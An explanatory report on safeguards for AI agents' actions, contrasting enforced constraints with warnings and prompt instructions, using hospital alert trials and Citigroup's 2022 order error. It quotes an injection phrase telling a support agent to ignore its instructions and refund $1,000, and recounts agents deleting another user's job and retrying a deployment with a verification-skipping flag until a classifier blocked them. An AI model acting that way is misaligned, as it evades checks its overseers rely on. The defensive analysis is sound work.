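# Enforced technical constraints versus warnings and reminders as safeguards for AI-generated actions

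## How an AI draft becomes an external change, and what can stop it

Software built on large language models drafts customer emails, refunds, court filings and database commands. Some of it can also carry out what it drafts, and engineers call such a system an agent. According to OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, an agent consists of a model, a set of tools (outside functions that fetch data or take actions) and instructions on how to behave. Some drafts will set a refund too high, address an email to the wrong customer or name the wrong database table. These errors do damage when the draft becomes an external change, meaning an effect outside the drafting tool, such as a message sent, an order placed, a record altered or deleted, or a document filed.

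Safeguards against such mistakes are either enforced constraints or reminders. An enforced constraint works whether or not a person or a model chooses to comply. A reminder, such as an on-screen warning, a training course, a policy text or an instruction in a prompt, works only if a person or a model heeds it. Strict wording does not change which kind a safeguard is. For example, a prompt that forbids refunds above $100 is a reminder even if it is written in capital letters, while a $100 cap on the payment account is a constraint even if the limit isn't written down anywhere.

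Enforced constraints and warnings are both older than AI. Two of the most direct comparisons between strict and dismissible safeguards, a pair of randomised hospital trials of prescribing alerts and Citigroup's mistaken share order of May 2022, did not involve AI. AI adds one complication, since the reminder may now go to a model instead of a person.

### One refund, from draft to payment

In a hypothetical case, a customer writes to an online shop that a lamp arrived broken, and the shop's AI support agent handles the message. The model first drafts a reply to the customer and a structured request, known as a tool call, that specifies a tool (issue a refund), an order number and the sum of $80. The tool call is only a proposal, since a model outputs text and a surrounding program has to turn that text into a command. The program may check the proposal or pass it straight on. It then executes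 the refund by calling the payment service with a credential, the key that identifies the shop and determines what the caller may do. The external change happens when the payment service moves $80 to the customer's card. This can be hours after execution if the payment settles overnight, whereas for an email the two are practically simultaneous.

Code can pause an action between the model's proposal and its execution. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a documentation page for developers, gives the example of a support agent with a tool that cancels orders. The developer marks the tool as needing approval. When the model calls it, the run records an interruption instead of executing the tool, and returns the pending action with a saved state. The shop's own application then approves or rejects the action, and the run resumes from where it stopped. Because the application can store the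 state, the decision may come much later, and the order is not cancelled in the meantime, whatever the model has concluded.

Errors can occur at any point before the payment. The model may confuse two orders by the same customer or misread the refund policy. It may also follow a hostile message, such as OpenAI's example of a user who tells the agent to ignore its previous instructions and refund $1,000 to the user's account. A safeguard's position in the sequence therefore determines which of these errors it can catch.

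### Permission, validation and workflow

A permission constraint removes the agent's ability to take an action. The shop can give the agent a credential that lets it read orders but not pay refunds, or one that lets it pay refunds only up to $100. The payment service then refuses any larger refund the agent attempts. Likewise, in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the program enforces the permission rules, while instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts. A user can deny a whole tool, which hides it from the model, or write a narrower rule that blocks only calls matching a pattern, such as the Unix command for deleting files. The narrower rule is weaker because a different command that deletes the same files may not match the pattern.

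A validation constraint tests the proposal and rejects it if it fails. The simplest form is a gate, a fixed program that checks a proposed action against current records, then allows or rejects it without using a model. For the broken lamp, a gate could look up the order, confirm that it belongs to this customer, and reject any refund larger than the amount the customer paid minus earlier refunds. OpenAI advises developers to put validation next to the tool that creates the side effect, because in its software, input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks only for the agent that gives the final answer. If a triage agent hands the lamp case to a refund agent, neither kind of check covers the refund call itself. A gate also needs a rule for what happens when it breaks down. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI recommends that the system fail closed, which means refusing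 the action when the reviewer times out or becomes unavailable.

A workflow constraint allows an action but changes how it is carried out. The shop may require a second employee to release refunds above a set sum. It may hold every outgoing email for ten minutes, send the agent's database changes to a staging copy first, or keep deleted records recoverable for thirty days. That last measure, an undo period, acts after the external change, so it helps only if the change is reversible and somebody notices the error in time. Sending an email, for example, cannot be reversed. OpenAI suggests rating each tool as low, medium or high risk on factors such as write access, reversibility and financial impact, and using the rating to trigger a pause or a further check.

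Stops also differ in who can lift them. The person or model acting cannot override a hard block (in hospitals, a "hard stop") alone. A soft block can be dismissed by the person acting, so it works as a reminder that takes an extra click. The same stop can be hard for one party and soft for another. According to Anthropic's documentation, deny rules in Claude Code apply in every mode, including the one that skips approval prompts. These rules are a hard block for the model, but a developer who controls the settings can remove them.

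### Reminders, and two forms that mix

Common reminders for people include a "check before sending" banner above the draft, a yearly course on the limits of AI, and a refund policy on the intranet. These can help only at the step where the draft is checked, and only if the workflow has a person check it.

Developers also give reminders to the model, by writing standing instructions into the prompt or loading the shop's refund policy into the text the model reads before each reply. These reminders act earlier, when the model drafts a proposal, and make wrong proposals rarer. OpenAI calls good instructions especially critical for agents and recommends turning existing policy documents into numbered steps that cover the edge cases, reasoning that less ambiguity means fewer errors. That may well be right, but if the model proposes the wrong refund anyway, the instruction does nothing to stop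 the payment.

Approval prompts and second signatures each work partly as an enforced constraint and partly as a warning. With an approval prompt, a person must allow or refuse one proposed action before it runs. The refund cannot go out until somebody clicks, but if that person approves it without reading the request, the error goes through just as it would with no check. A second signature has the same limit, because the workflow can guarantee that a second employee signs but not that the employee reads the request. Course slides from UT Austin on agent permissions separate two questions: what can the agent touch, and when must it ask? Limits on what it can touch hold even when the agent is wrong about what it is doing. A single tool can combine both kinds of control. In Anthropic's Claude Code, users can sort actions under deny, ask and allow rules, which the program applies in that order,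 so a denial always overrides a prompt.

The other mixed form is the classifier, a model that judges each proposed action. Its block is enforced, but its judgement can be wrong. Its advantage over a gate is that it can catch cases that no fixed rule anticipated. Anthropic describes a user who asked an agent to cancel "my job" on a computing cluster. The agent searched the cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The command was valid and nothing in its form was suspicious, but the classifier blocked it because the job might have belonged to someone else. In another of Anthropic's examples, a deployment command failed a preliminary check, and the agent tried again with a flag that skips verification. The check was only a soft block because the agent could try to bypass it, so the hard block came from the classifier.

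### Counting what gets through

A little arithmetic makes these safeguards comparable. Let an agent propose N actions, of which a share p is harmful. The catch rate c is the share of harmful actions that a safeguard stops. A false block is a legitimate action that a safeguard stops, and f is the rate at which this happens. Then

- harmful actions that get through: N · p · (1 − c)
- legitimate actions stopped: N · (1 − p) · f

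Suppose the shop's agent proposes 10,000 refunds and emails in a month, of which 50 (0.5%) are harmful and 9,950 are legitimate. Suppose also that two alternative safeguards each stop 1% of the legitimate actions, but one stops 20% of the harmful ones and the other stops 90%. These catch rates are fairly close to those in an experiment with coding agents that Simon Willison reports, where people refused 13.6% of planted dangerous commands and a classifier would have blocked 89%.

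| Catch rate | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions let through | Legitimate actions stopped | Share of stops that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10 | 40 | about 100 | 9% |
| 90% | 45 | 5 | about 100 | 31% |

More than two-thirds of the actions blocked by even the better safeguard are legitimate, because legitimate actions outnumber harmful ones by 199 to 1. If H is the loss from a harmful action and B is the loss from a false block, the safeguard is worth using when p · c · H exceeds (1 − p) · f · B. With the numbers above, the 90% safeguard breaks even when H is about 2.2 times B, and the 20% safeguard when H is about ten times B. The loss from a deleted customer database easily exceeds both thresholds. A mistaken three-dollar refund may fall below both if each false block takes an employee ten minutes to sort out.

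Real values of c and f are scarce, and they depend on what the test includes. According to Anthropic's own figures, given in the abstract of *Measuring the Permission Gate*, the classifier in Claude Code blocks 0.4% of legitimate actions and misses 17% of harmful ones. At those rates, it would let 8 or 9 harmful actions through in the invented month and block about 40 legitimate ones. The abstract also reports that the classifier missed a significantly higher share of harmful actions in an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks.

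In the formula, a reminder or a better prompt lowers p, the share of actions that are harmful. If it halves that share, the 20% safeguard lets through 20 harmful actions instead of 40, without adding false blocks. But the number of legitimate actions stopped hardly changes, so as the agent becomes more reliable, a larger share of the stops are mistaken. For the 90% safeguard, the share of correct stops falls from 31% to about 18%.

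This hardly matters for a gate, which tests the ten-thousandth refund exactly as it tested the first, but it may matter a great deal for a person. Alert fatigue occurs when people pay less attention to warnings or prompts because they keep repeating and most concern nothing harmful. If the shop asks an employee to approve all 10,000 actions, one request in 200 concerns something harmful, and the employee spends most of the month confirming that nothing is wrong. To the extent that alert fatigue sets in, c falls as the number of prompts grows instead of staying fixed.

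Automation bias is a separate weakness, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it or even when one's own evidence contradicts it. It doesn't depend on repetition, so it can occur with the first draft an employee sees if the draft looks competent enough. Fewer prompts might reduce alert fatigue without changing automation bias.

OpenAI recommends combining several specialised guardrails because one is unlikely to give enough protection and several together make an agent more resilient. A second safeguard reduces harm only if it catches harmful actions that the first one misses. If two safeguards each catch 90% of harmful actions and their misses are unrelated, only 1% of harmful actions pass both, which is half an action in the invented month instead of 5. If they miss exactly the same cases, 5 still get through. The share that passes both is (1 − c₁) · (1 − c₂′), where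 c₁ is the first safeguard's catch rate and c₂′ is the second's catch rate among the cases that the first one missed. A vendor would normally quote the second safeguard's catch rate on all harmful actions, which can be excellent even when c₂′ is close to zero. A second safeguard can also add false blocks. If two safeguards each wrongly block 1% of legitimate actions, and those blocks fall on different actions, together they stop about 198 legitimate actions instead of 100.

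Safeguards tend to miss the same cases when they check the same evidence. In a diagram in OpenAI's guide, two model-based classifiers, a moderation service and a set of fixed rules all vet the user's message. An honest complaint about a broken lamp correctly passes all of them. If the model then refunds the wrong order, these checks won't catch the error because they have already run. A gate that reads the order record or a person who opens the customer's account would be checking new evidence. A person who reads only the model's summary would not, and may look less closely if they know a classifier has already passed the action.

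### The ranking that safety engineering assumes

Long before AI agents, safety engineers settled on an order of preference among safeguards. The standard version comes from the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the workplace safety institute within the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The CDC's *Hierarchy of Controls* has five levels, from most to least preferred:

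1. Elimination: remove the hazard.
2. Substitution: replace it with something safer.
3. Engineering controls: keep it away from the worker with barriers, ventilation or modified equipment.
4. Administrative controls: change how people work, through training, job rotation or rest breaks.
5. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators.

The levels are ordered for a reason similar to the distinction between constraints and reminders. The top three control exposure "without significant human interaction", while the bottom two require continuing effort from workers and supervisors. The CDC expects engineering controls to cost more at the start but usually less to run over the long term.

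The CDC's categories apply to software by analogy, and the analogy is loose in places. Elimination would mean giving an agent no refund tool. Substitution might mean a tool that can only prepare a refund for a human to issue, and a gate resembles a machine guard. Training is an administrative control in both settings. However, the CDC's list does not mention warnings, and it classes limits on access to dangerous areas as administrative controls, while in software access limits are among the most firmly enforced controls.

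A guard over a saw blade always keeps hands away without having to tell a good cut from a bad one, whereas a check on refunds has to separate right refunds from wrong ones that look much the same, so it will block some legitimate refunds. According to the CDC, the most effective engineering controls do not interfere with the work or make it harder, and they prevent users from tampering with them. A software check that stops many legitimate refunds interferes with the work and gives employees a motive to tamper with it. The case for ranking constraints above reminders is therefore strongest for permissions, which require no judgement about the individual action, and weaker for classifiers, which have to judge every action.

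The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, implies a similar order. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, and Article 9(5), as consolidated on the European Commission's *Article 9* page, requires three kinds of risk management measure from their providers. Providers must eliminate or reduce risks through design and development, as far as technically feasible. Where appropriate, they must add mitigation and control measures for risks that they cannot eliminate. They must also give information and, where appropriate, training to the organisations that deploy the system. The Act doesn't state that design outranks information and training, but it implies this by listing design first and using the second kind of measure for the risks that remain after design.

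Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, combines enforced constraints with reminders. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, a high-risk system must come with means of human oversight, including ways to override its output and a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The Act also names automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output without checking it, but requires the provider only to enable overseers to "remain aware" of it, which is a reminder. Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a list. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. This is a workflow constraint written into law, although legislators may waive it for police, migration, border and asylum uses where they consider it disproportionate.

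None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety law already covers. It also softened a training duty that extends well beyond high-risk systems. Companies that provide or deploy AI previously had to ensure that their staff were AI-literate, and now have to take measures to support that literacy. Lawmakers cited the burden of compliance, especially on smaller firms, and did not argue that training is ineffective. Technical standards are meant to spell out the high-risk duties, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, lists only one as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.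 A shop's refund agent would probably fall outside the high-risk categories anyway, so for such an agent the Act matters as a statement of what lawmakers think should come first.

The ranking is an assumption in both its factory and legal versions. The CDC gives reasons for it and the Act builds on something like it, but neither text has data on how well a gate, a classifier, an approval prompt or a warning works on actions that an AI has drafted. The hospital trials, the Citigroup order and the records of coding agents, booking agents and court filings can be used to test it, because they show how often people and models heeded the reminders and what the constraints wrongly blocked.

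## Prescribing alerts in two randomised hospital trials

In August 2006, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania began two trials of safeguards in the drug-ordering software at two Philadelphia hospitals. Doctors and nurse practitioners wrote the orders and fixed rules in the software checked them, with no AI involved. Each trial randomly assigned clinicians to a stronger or weaker safeguard against giving a patient warfarin, which thins the blood, together with another drug that makes bleeding more likely. The stronger safeguard stopped the order in one trial, and in the other only required the prescriber to respond before continuing. Because assignment was random, the safeguard is the most likely explanation for any large difference in what the two groups ordered.

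### A block that took a phone call to pass

The trial of the block concerned prescriptions that combined warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic sold as Bactrim or Septra. It included 1,981 clinicians and ran from 9 August 2006 to 13 February 2007 (Strom, Schinnar and Aberra, 2010, *Unintended effects of a computerized physician order entry nearly hard-stop alert*). Brian Strom, who led the research, told Penn Medicine that this was one of very few drug interactions "that have been shown to matter", so the rule had a better medical case than most.

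The rule fired when a resident physician or nurse practitioner ordered one of the two drugs for a patient already on the other, or ordered both at once. According to HealthExec's *AIM Feature*, the prescriber then saw a pop-up message that the order could not go through. The prescriber could get past the block by entering the prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia, a lung infection that threatens people with weak immune systems, as the reason for the order. Otherwise, the prescriber had to leave the software and phone a pharmacist. This was a hard block for most orders because the phone call required a second person, but a prescriber could claim the pneumonia exception alone. Penn Medicine calls this a "nearly hard stop".

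The control group kept the hospitals' existing safeguard, in which a pharmacist phoned the prescriber about the combination and recommended stopping it. The call was a reminder, since the prescriber could leave the order unchanged. But a colleague's call is presumably harder to ignore than an on-screen message, so the trial compared the block with a fairly strong reminder.

Clinicians who met the block still gave what the researchers called the desired response far more often than the control group, to 111 of 194 alerts (57.2%) against 20 of 148 (13.5%). Their adjusted odds of continuing with the order were about an eighth of the control group's (odds ratio 0.12, 95% confidence interval 0.045 to 0.33). For the other 83 alerts in the block group, the clinician ordered the drug again, and 78 of these orders were for warfarin.

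A response counted as desired if the prescriber went ten minutes without reordering the drug that had set off the alert. This is a fair measure of whether the block changed behaviour, but it doesn't measure the share of errors caught, because some of the orders were correct. Penn Medicine reports that about 300 patients a year at the two hospitals receive both drugs, and that some of them, such as certain HIV patients, need both. A prescriber who entered a valid exception and reordered counted as a failure. One who phoned the pharmacist after eleven minutes counted as a success, as did one who gave up on a drug that the patient needed. The rule may also have undercounted desired responses in the control group, because a doctor who followed a pharmacist's advice would still have counted as a failure if the pharmacist took longer than ten minutes to ring.

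Ten minutes is also a short time for concluding that a prescriber has changed their mind. In *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, a later study of drug alerts, many physicians accepted an alert and then placed the same order again, so the researchers counted an identical order within 48 hours as an override.

### Why the trial stopped early

The researchers stopped the trial after six months instead of the planned seven. Four patients in the group assigned to the block had waited for a drug they needed, two for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. The delays lasted up to three days, according to International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment*, although Penn Medicine states that none of the four was harmed.

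The hospitals' ethics board had at first objected to the trial because it thought the block was so obviously beneficial that leaving half the clinicians without it might be unethical. It let the study go ahead only if the researchers monitored for harm, and that monitoring uncovered the delays. The trial's main outcome alone would not have revealed the problem, because it could not distinguish patients whose doctors heeded the warning from those whose doctors never reordered the drug.

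In an editorial published with the paper, David Bates of Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston singled out the antibiotic delays. The drug is the best treatment for some serious infections, and he judged that going without it was riskier for these patients than taking it with warfarin. Prescribers could type in an exception only for preventing one infection, so a doctor treating an existing infection had to make the phone call.

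Strom thought the delays probably happened because prescribers got distracted partway through and never phoned the pharmacist. If he was right, the safeguard failed at the one step that still relied on memory. The software stopped the order every time, but the patient's treatment then depended on a busy doctor remembering to call. For legitimate orders, the constraint was in effect a weak reminder, because nothing on the screen would prompt the doctor again unless somebody re-entered the order.

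If the clinicians who met the block had behaved like the control group, about 26 of their 194 alerts would have ended in the desired response instead of 111. By this rough estimate, the block held back about 85 extra orders for at least ten minutes. It also caused four known delays, or one for about every 21 orders held back. Whether the block did more good than harm depends on how many of the 85 orders were mistakes and on how a missed infection or clot compares with the added risk of bleeding, neither of which can be determined from a count of reorders.

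### An alert that only demanded a reason

The same team ran a companion trial on non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), painkillers such as ibuprofen, reported in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response* (Strom, Schinnar and colleagues, 2010). The trial assigned 1,963 clinicians to one of two alerts between 2 August 2006 and 15 December 2007. The control group saw the commercial software's standard alert, which required no response. According to the registry entry in MedPath's *Warfarin and Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs (NSAID) Customized Alert*, the other group saw an alert that made prescribers pause and enter a reason for overriding it. The order could then proceed, so this was a soft block.

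The team expected that requiring a reason would significantly reduce these orders, but it did not. The desired response followed 25% of alerts that required a reason and 28% of those that didn't. The adjusted odds ratio for inappropriate ordering was 1.22, with a confidence interval from 0.69 to 2.16. This interval is compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm, but not with an effect close to that of the block.

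| | Warfarin with the antibiotic | Warfarin with an NSAID |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger safeguard | Order stops unless the prescriber types one permitted reason or phones a pharmacist | Prescriber must enter a reason, then the order can proceed |
| Weaker safeguard | Phone call from a pharmacist | On-screen alert that needs no answer |
| Desired response, stronger safeguard | 57.2% (111 of 194) | 25% (114 of 464) |
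| Desired response, weaker safeguard | 13.5% (20 of 148) | 28% (154 of 560) |
| Odds ratio for going ahead with the order | 0.12 | 1.22 |

Together, the trials suggest that an alert prescribers must click through is a different kind of safeguard from one that blocks the order, and that making the first harder to override does not make it equivalent to the second. Prescribers can enter a required reason in a few seconds, and because any reason is accepted, they can do so without reconsidering the order.

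Comparing the two trials provides weaker evidence than comparing the groups within each, because neither trial randomised clinicians between a block and a required reason for the same drugs. Doctors may have thought the painkillers less dangerous than the antibiotic, so a required reason might have worked better in the antibiotic trial. The control groups also differed. However, both trials drew on resident physicians and nurse practitioners at the same two hospitals and overlapped by six months, so differences in staff are unlikely to explain the difference in results.

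### How often clinicians override ordinary alerts

Most drug alerts in hospitals resemble those in the NSAID trial. van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 17 papers and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of alerts. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found almost the same range, 46% to 96%, across 23 studies. Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari (2023), in *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found that physicians at a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, overrode 6,551 (92%) of the 7,098 drug interaction alerts they received in 2020. The reason they gave most often was that they would monitor the patient as recommended.

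An override may be the right decision, so these figures don't measure how often reminders fail. In the studies that Poly and colleagues collected, reviewers checked the patients' charts and judged between 29% and 100% of overrides appropriate. Doctors were usually right to dismiss allergy alerts, for instance because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. For drug interaction alerts, the share of appropriate overrides ranged from 0% to 95%. Alert fatigue probably explains some of the inappropriate overrides, and it develops partly because doctors see so many alerts that they are right to dismiss.

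These figures also give an idea of what would happen if a hospital turned its existing alerts into hard blocks. At one academic hospital in the Poly review, clinicians overrode 96.2% of alerts, and a pharmacist judged 84.5% of those overrides appropriate. For every 1,000 alerts, a hard block would therefore have held up about 813 correct orders and might have stopped about 149 inappropriate ones. In a set of outpatient practices, doctors overrode 60% of drug interaction alerts, and reviewers found only 12% of those overrides appropriate. A block there would have held up about 72 correct orders per 1,000 alerts and might have stopped about 530 inappropriate ones. Choosing which alerts to block by their override rate alone would have been a mistake, because the alerts overridden more often were the worse candidates.

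### What the reviews found

Hard-stop alerts, which block an action, usually change what clinicians do. *Efficacy and unintended consequences of hard-stop alerts in electronic health record systems* (Powers, Shiffman and colleagues, 2018) reviewed studies of these alerts in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. Depending on the kind of outcome, 79% or 88% of the studies reported an improvement. Only four studies compared a hard stop directly with a soft one, and the hard stop did better in three. Eleven studies reported unintended consequences, including clinicians avoiding the alert and delays in treatment.

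Softer alerts look almost as good if one counts studies in the same way. Bell, Khimji and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, collected 69 studies of prescribing alerts of every kind, and 58 of them (84%) reported better prescribing. But the benefit appeared in only 8 of the 13 randomised trials, which have the stronger design, but in 50 of the 56 studies that compared periods before and after an alert. Only 12 of those 56 accounted for seasonal changes, so in many of them it would be hard to tell an alert's effect from ordinary drift. The trials had weaknesses too, as only two of the 13 clearly kept whoever enrolled clinicians from foreseeing which group came next (allocation concealment).

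A count of favourable studies also does not show how large the effects were, and 58 of the 69 studies did not report patient outcomes. This gap matters because a study can succeed on prescribing without showing a benefit for patients, which is how Bell and colleagues classify the Philadelphia block.

Results also depend on what the alert is for. In *The role of electronic health records systems in de-implementing low-value care*, a review of attempts to cut unnecessary tests and treatments, only 12 of 28 studies of alerts had favourable findings. *Computerized Clinical Decision Support To Prevent Medication Errors and Adverse Drug Events*, a review for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, rated the evidence that alert systems reduce medication errors as moderate, and the evidence that they prevent injuries from drugs as low. It found the net benefit hard to estimate because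 researchers mostly measured benefits and harms in separate studies. The trial of the Philadelphia block is one of the few that found both benefits and harms.

### A block on repeat tests, and a red outline

Duplicate laboratory orders are less dangerous than drug interactions and easier for a program to detect. *Assessment of Unintentional Duplicate Orders by Emergency Department Clinicians* (Horng, Joseph and colleagues, 2019) describes a hard block that Procop and colleagues had studied earlier. The block covered more than 1,200 tests, and physicians had to phone the laboratory to repeat one. They called after only 3% of alerts. The hospital avoided $183,586 in costs over two years, or about $250 a day, though that figure excludes the time physicians spent on the phone.

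The 3% could mean that almost all the repeat orders were mistakes, or that some physicians wanted the test but not enough to phone for it. The difference usually matters little for a routine blood test, but in the Philadelphia trial the same reluctance to phone could leave a patient without an antibiotic.

Horng and colleagues tested a much gentler alert in the emergency department of a Boston hospital. If somebody had already ordered an item during the patient's visit, the software drew a red outline around its checkbox. The outline blocked nothing and required no response. Yet unintentional duplicate orders fell by 49% for laboratory tests and by 40% for X-rays and other imaging. Duplicate medication orders did not fall, though there were few of them to begin with.

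This reminder worked, and its timing is a plausible reason. The outline appeared while the clinician was still choosing what to order, whereas a pop-up usually appears after the choice is made, when the clinician would have to reverse it. The clinicians also had no reason to resist, because the researchers counted only duplicates that somebody later cancelled, which were mostly orders that nobody wanted. Reminders seem to work best when they supply a fact that the person lacks. The Philadelphia alerts required doctors to change a decision they may have made knowing about the interaction and accepting the risk. The outline study had no control group, however, so some of the fall in duplicates may have had other causes.

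### Workarounds

People who are blocked may look for a way to satisfy the block without doing what it is meant to make them do. Ross Koppel and colleagues documented a well-known case in *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems* (2008). In the hospitals they studied, nurses were supposed to scan the barcodes on the patient's wristband and the medicine before giving a drug, so that the software could compare both with the doctor's order. Some nurses instead kept copies of patients' barcodes on carts, scanners or doorframes and scanned those. The software then recorded a correct match, although the scan no longer proved that the right patient was in the bed.

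Koppel and colleagues traced the workarounds to smudged labels, soaked or missing wristbands, flat batteries, poor wireless reception and emergencies, so carelessness does not explain most of them. The nurses had patients waiting for medicine and often could not complete the check as designed. Such workarounds can be worse than open overrides, because the log shows when a doctor has dismissed an alert, while scanning a copied barcode leaves a record that everything was in order.

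A prescriber in a hurry could have taken a similar shortcut around the Philadelphia block by typing in the prevention of *Pneumocystis* pneumonia as the reason, whether or not it was true. Developers respond to much the same pressure when they write broad allow-rules to escape a coding agent's approval prompts. To reduce workarounds, *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, recommends that hospitals involve physicians and pharmacists in deciding where hard stops go.

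### When a hard block is safe

Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard alerts "extremely judiciously", where there is no alternative. His example was prescribing isotretinoin, an acne drug that can cause birth defects, to a pregnant woman. A rule against that order needs only two facts, the drug and the pregnancy, and when both are correct the order is almost always wrong. A precise rule has to identify the error itself rather than a combination that often accompanies it. The warfarin rule was just as good at recognising its pair of drugs, but that pair was a mistake for one patient and necessary treatment for another.

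Even a well-designed rule can fail when the records it reads are incomplete, and so can programmed checks on an AI agent's actions. In *System-Wide, Electronic Health Record–Based Medication Alerts for Appropriate Prescribing*, a pilot trial of alerts for newer blood thinners, 16 of 243 alerts (6.6%) were false because of incomplete data. Two further situations exposed faults in the alerts' design or operation, although the designers had involved users from the start. A false alert took a moment of the prescriber's attention, whereas a hard block with the same error rate would have delayed a blood thinner for 16 patients whose prescriptions were fine.

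Exceptions should also be rare, for the patients' sake and because people tolerate a block more readily if they seldom meet it. TechTarget, reporting on the Powers review, notes that one hospital study attributed clinicians' acceptance of its hard stops to how infrequently they appeared. The repeat-test block did well by that standard, since 3% of its alerts led to a phone call. A rule to which some 300 patients a year might need an exception was a poor candidate for a block.

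The remaining exceptions need a fast route to approval, preferably one that does not rely on the blocked person's memory. Strom suggested that a simpler process might have reduced the delays. The system could send the blocked order straight to a pharmacist with a deadline for an answer, much as OpenAI's software for agents stores a paused action until somebody approves or rejects it. The trial did not test this. After it ended, the hospitals went back to having the pharmacist phone the prescriber. A doctor could no longer leave a patient untreated by forgetting to call, but that safeguard had produced the desired response only 13.5% of the time.

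## Citigroup's mistaken share order of May 2022

On 2 May 2022, Citigroup's London trading business applied both hard and soft blocks to the same order in the same minute, whereas the Philadelphia trials gave different safeguards to different clinicians. A trader who meant to sell $58 million of shares created an order for $444 billion, and $1.4 billion of shares had been sold by the time the trader cancelled it. The incident did not involve AI. A person made the typing error, and the trading algorithm only divided the order into smaller pieces.

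Two British regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), fined the bank and published detailed accounts. The FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) reconstructs the morning almost minute by minute. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the PRA, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks, also covers four years of earlier audits and trading incidents.

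### A value typed into the quantity field

That morning, a client asked to sell futures on the MSCI World Index, which tracks shares worldwide. To offset part of the risk this created for the bank, the trader planned to sell a basket of European shares. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was down, so at 08:54 the trader entered the order directly into PTE, the desk's order system.

PTE let traders set the size of a basket by its value or by the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth about $7,700, so PTE created 349 share orders totaling $444 billion across 13 countries.

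The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. The price feed for that field was unavailable, so the software used a price of −1. Multiplying this by 58 million units gave −58,000,000, the number the trader expected except for the minus sign. Other fields on the screen showed the correct total, but the trader didn't check them. An empty field would have been safer, because the trader could not have mistaken it for confirmation.

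### 711 warnings and one button

At 08:56, PTE opened a pop-up with 711 warnings, 65 for hard blocks and 646 for soft blocks. It showed 18 lines at a time, so reading the whole list would have meant scrolling through 39 more screens. The trader could choose "Cancel all" or "Override soft warnings", and chose the second without scrolling to the end, which dismissed every soft block at once.

The most relevant warning was at the bottom of the list. PTE had a soft block on any basket worth more than $100 million, and this basket was worth more than 4,000 times that. But because the market data was missing, PTE reported only that it could not find the total. The outage therefore weakened both the field the trader relied on and the warning that should have contradicted it.

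The hard blocks applied to each share order separately and stopped any order above $2 billion or 200 million shares. They cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion, or 56% of the basket by value, while the soft blocks stopped nothing. This is an unusually direct comparison because both kinds of block faced the same trader and the same order at the same moment. The hard blocks also had a weakness, which was that they stopped only what their rules covered. PTE still let the trader send the other 291 orders, although 58 impossibly large ones were good evidence that the whole basket was wrong. Without those 58 stocks, the basket would also not have matched the index properly.

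The FCA criticised the pop-up's design and argued that good pop-ups help traders pause and review an order. That may be true, but the trader's response to the next screen is a reason for doubt. The trader clicked "OK" on a final confirmation box that showed the number of orders and their correct total value, about $196 billion, with no list of 711 warnings around it.

Neither regulator explains why, but habit is one possibility. In November 2020, another order from the same desk had gone wrong after the software wrongly applied a price limit and a trader closed a PTE pop-up that correctly described the problem. According to the PRA, the trader indicated that traders often received that pop-up because of problems with market data and price limits. This sounds like alert fatigue, though it is one trader's account.

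This case can't show how often the soft blocks caught errors, because regulators don't publish a notice when a trader reads a warning and cancels a bad order. Citigroup may not have known either. Its internal auditors reported in August 2020 that, in its European business, nobody monitored whether overrides of PTE's soft blocks were appropriate. They warned that erroneous orders might be executed and disrupt the market.

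### From $196 billion to $1.4 billion

The remaining orders went to CitiSmart, the bank's electronic trading system, which rejected seven more because of missing data and markets closed for the holiday. Published amounts differ depending on whether they count these seven orders, worth $7 billion, as stopped. PTE's hard blocks alone stopped $248 billion and let $196 billion through. The FCA included the seven orders in its press release, which gives $255 billion stopped and $189 billion let through.

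| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket created in PTE | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by PTE's hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Sent to CitiSmart | 291 | $196 billion |
| Rejected by CitiSmart | 7 | $7 billion |
| Accepted for trading | 284 | $189 billion |
| Suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade until the cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Actually sold | parts of 283 | $1.4 billion |

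Citigroup sold less than 1% of the $189 billion, largely because the trader had selected an algorithm that spreads an order over the day. It sold about $100 million of shares a minute. This left time for somebody to notice the mistake, as holding outgoing emails for ten minutes does, although nobody had chosen the algorithm as a safeguard against typing errors. Four controls in CitiSmart also suspended most of the orders partway through.

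Even so, during the sales an index of European shares fell just over 4% within five minutes, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

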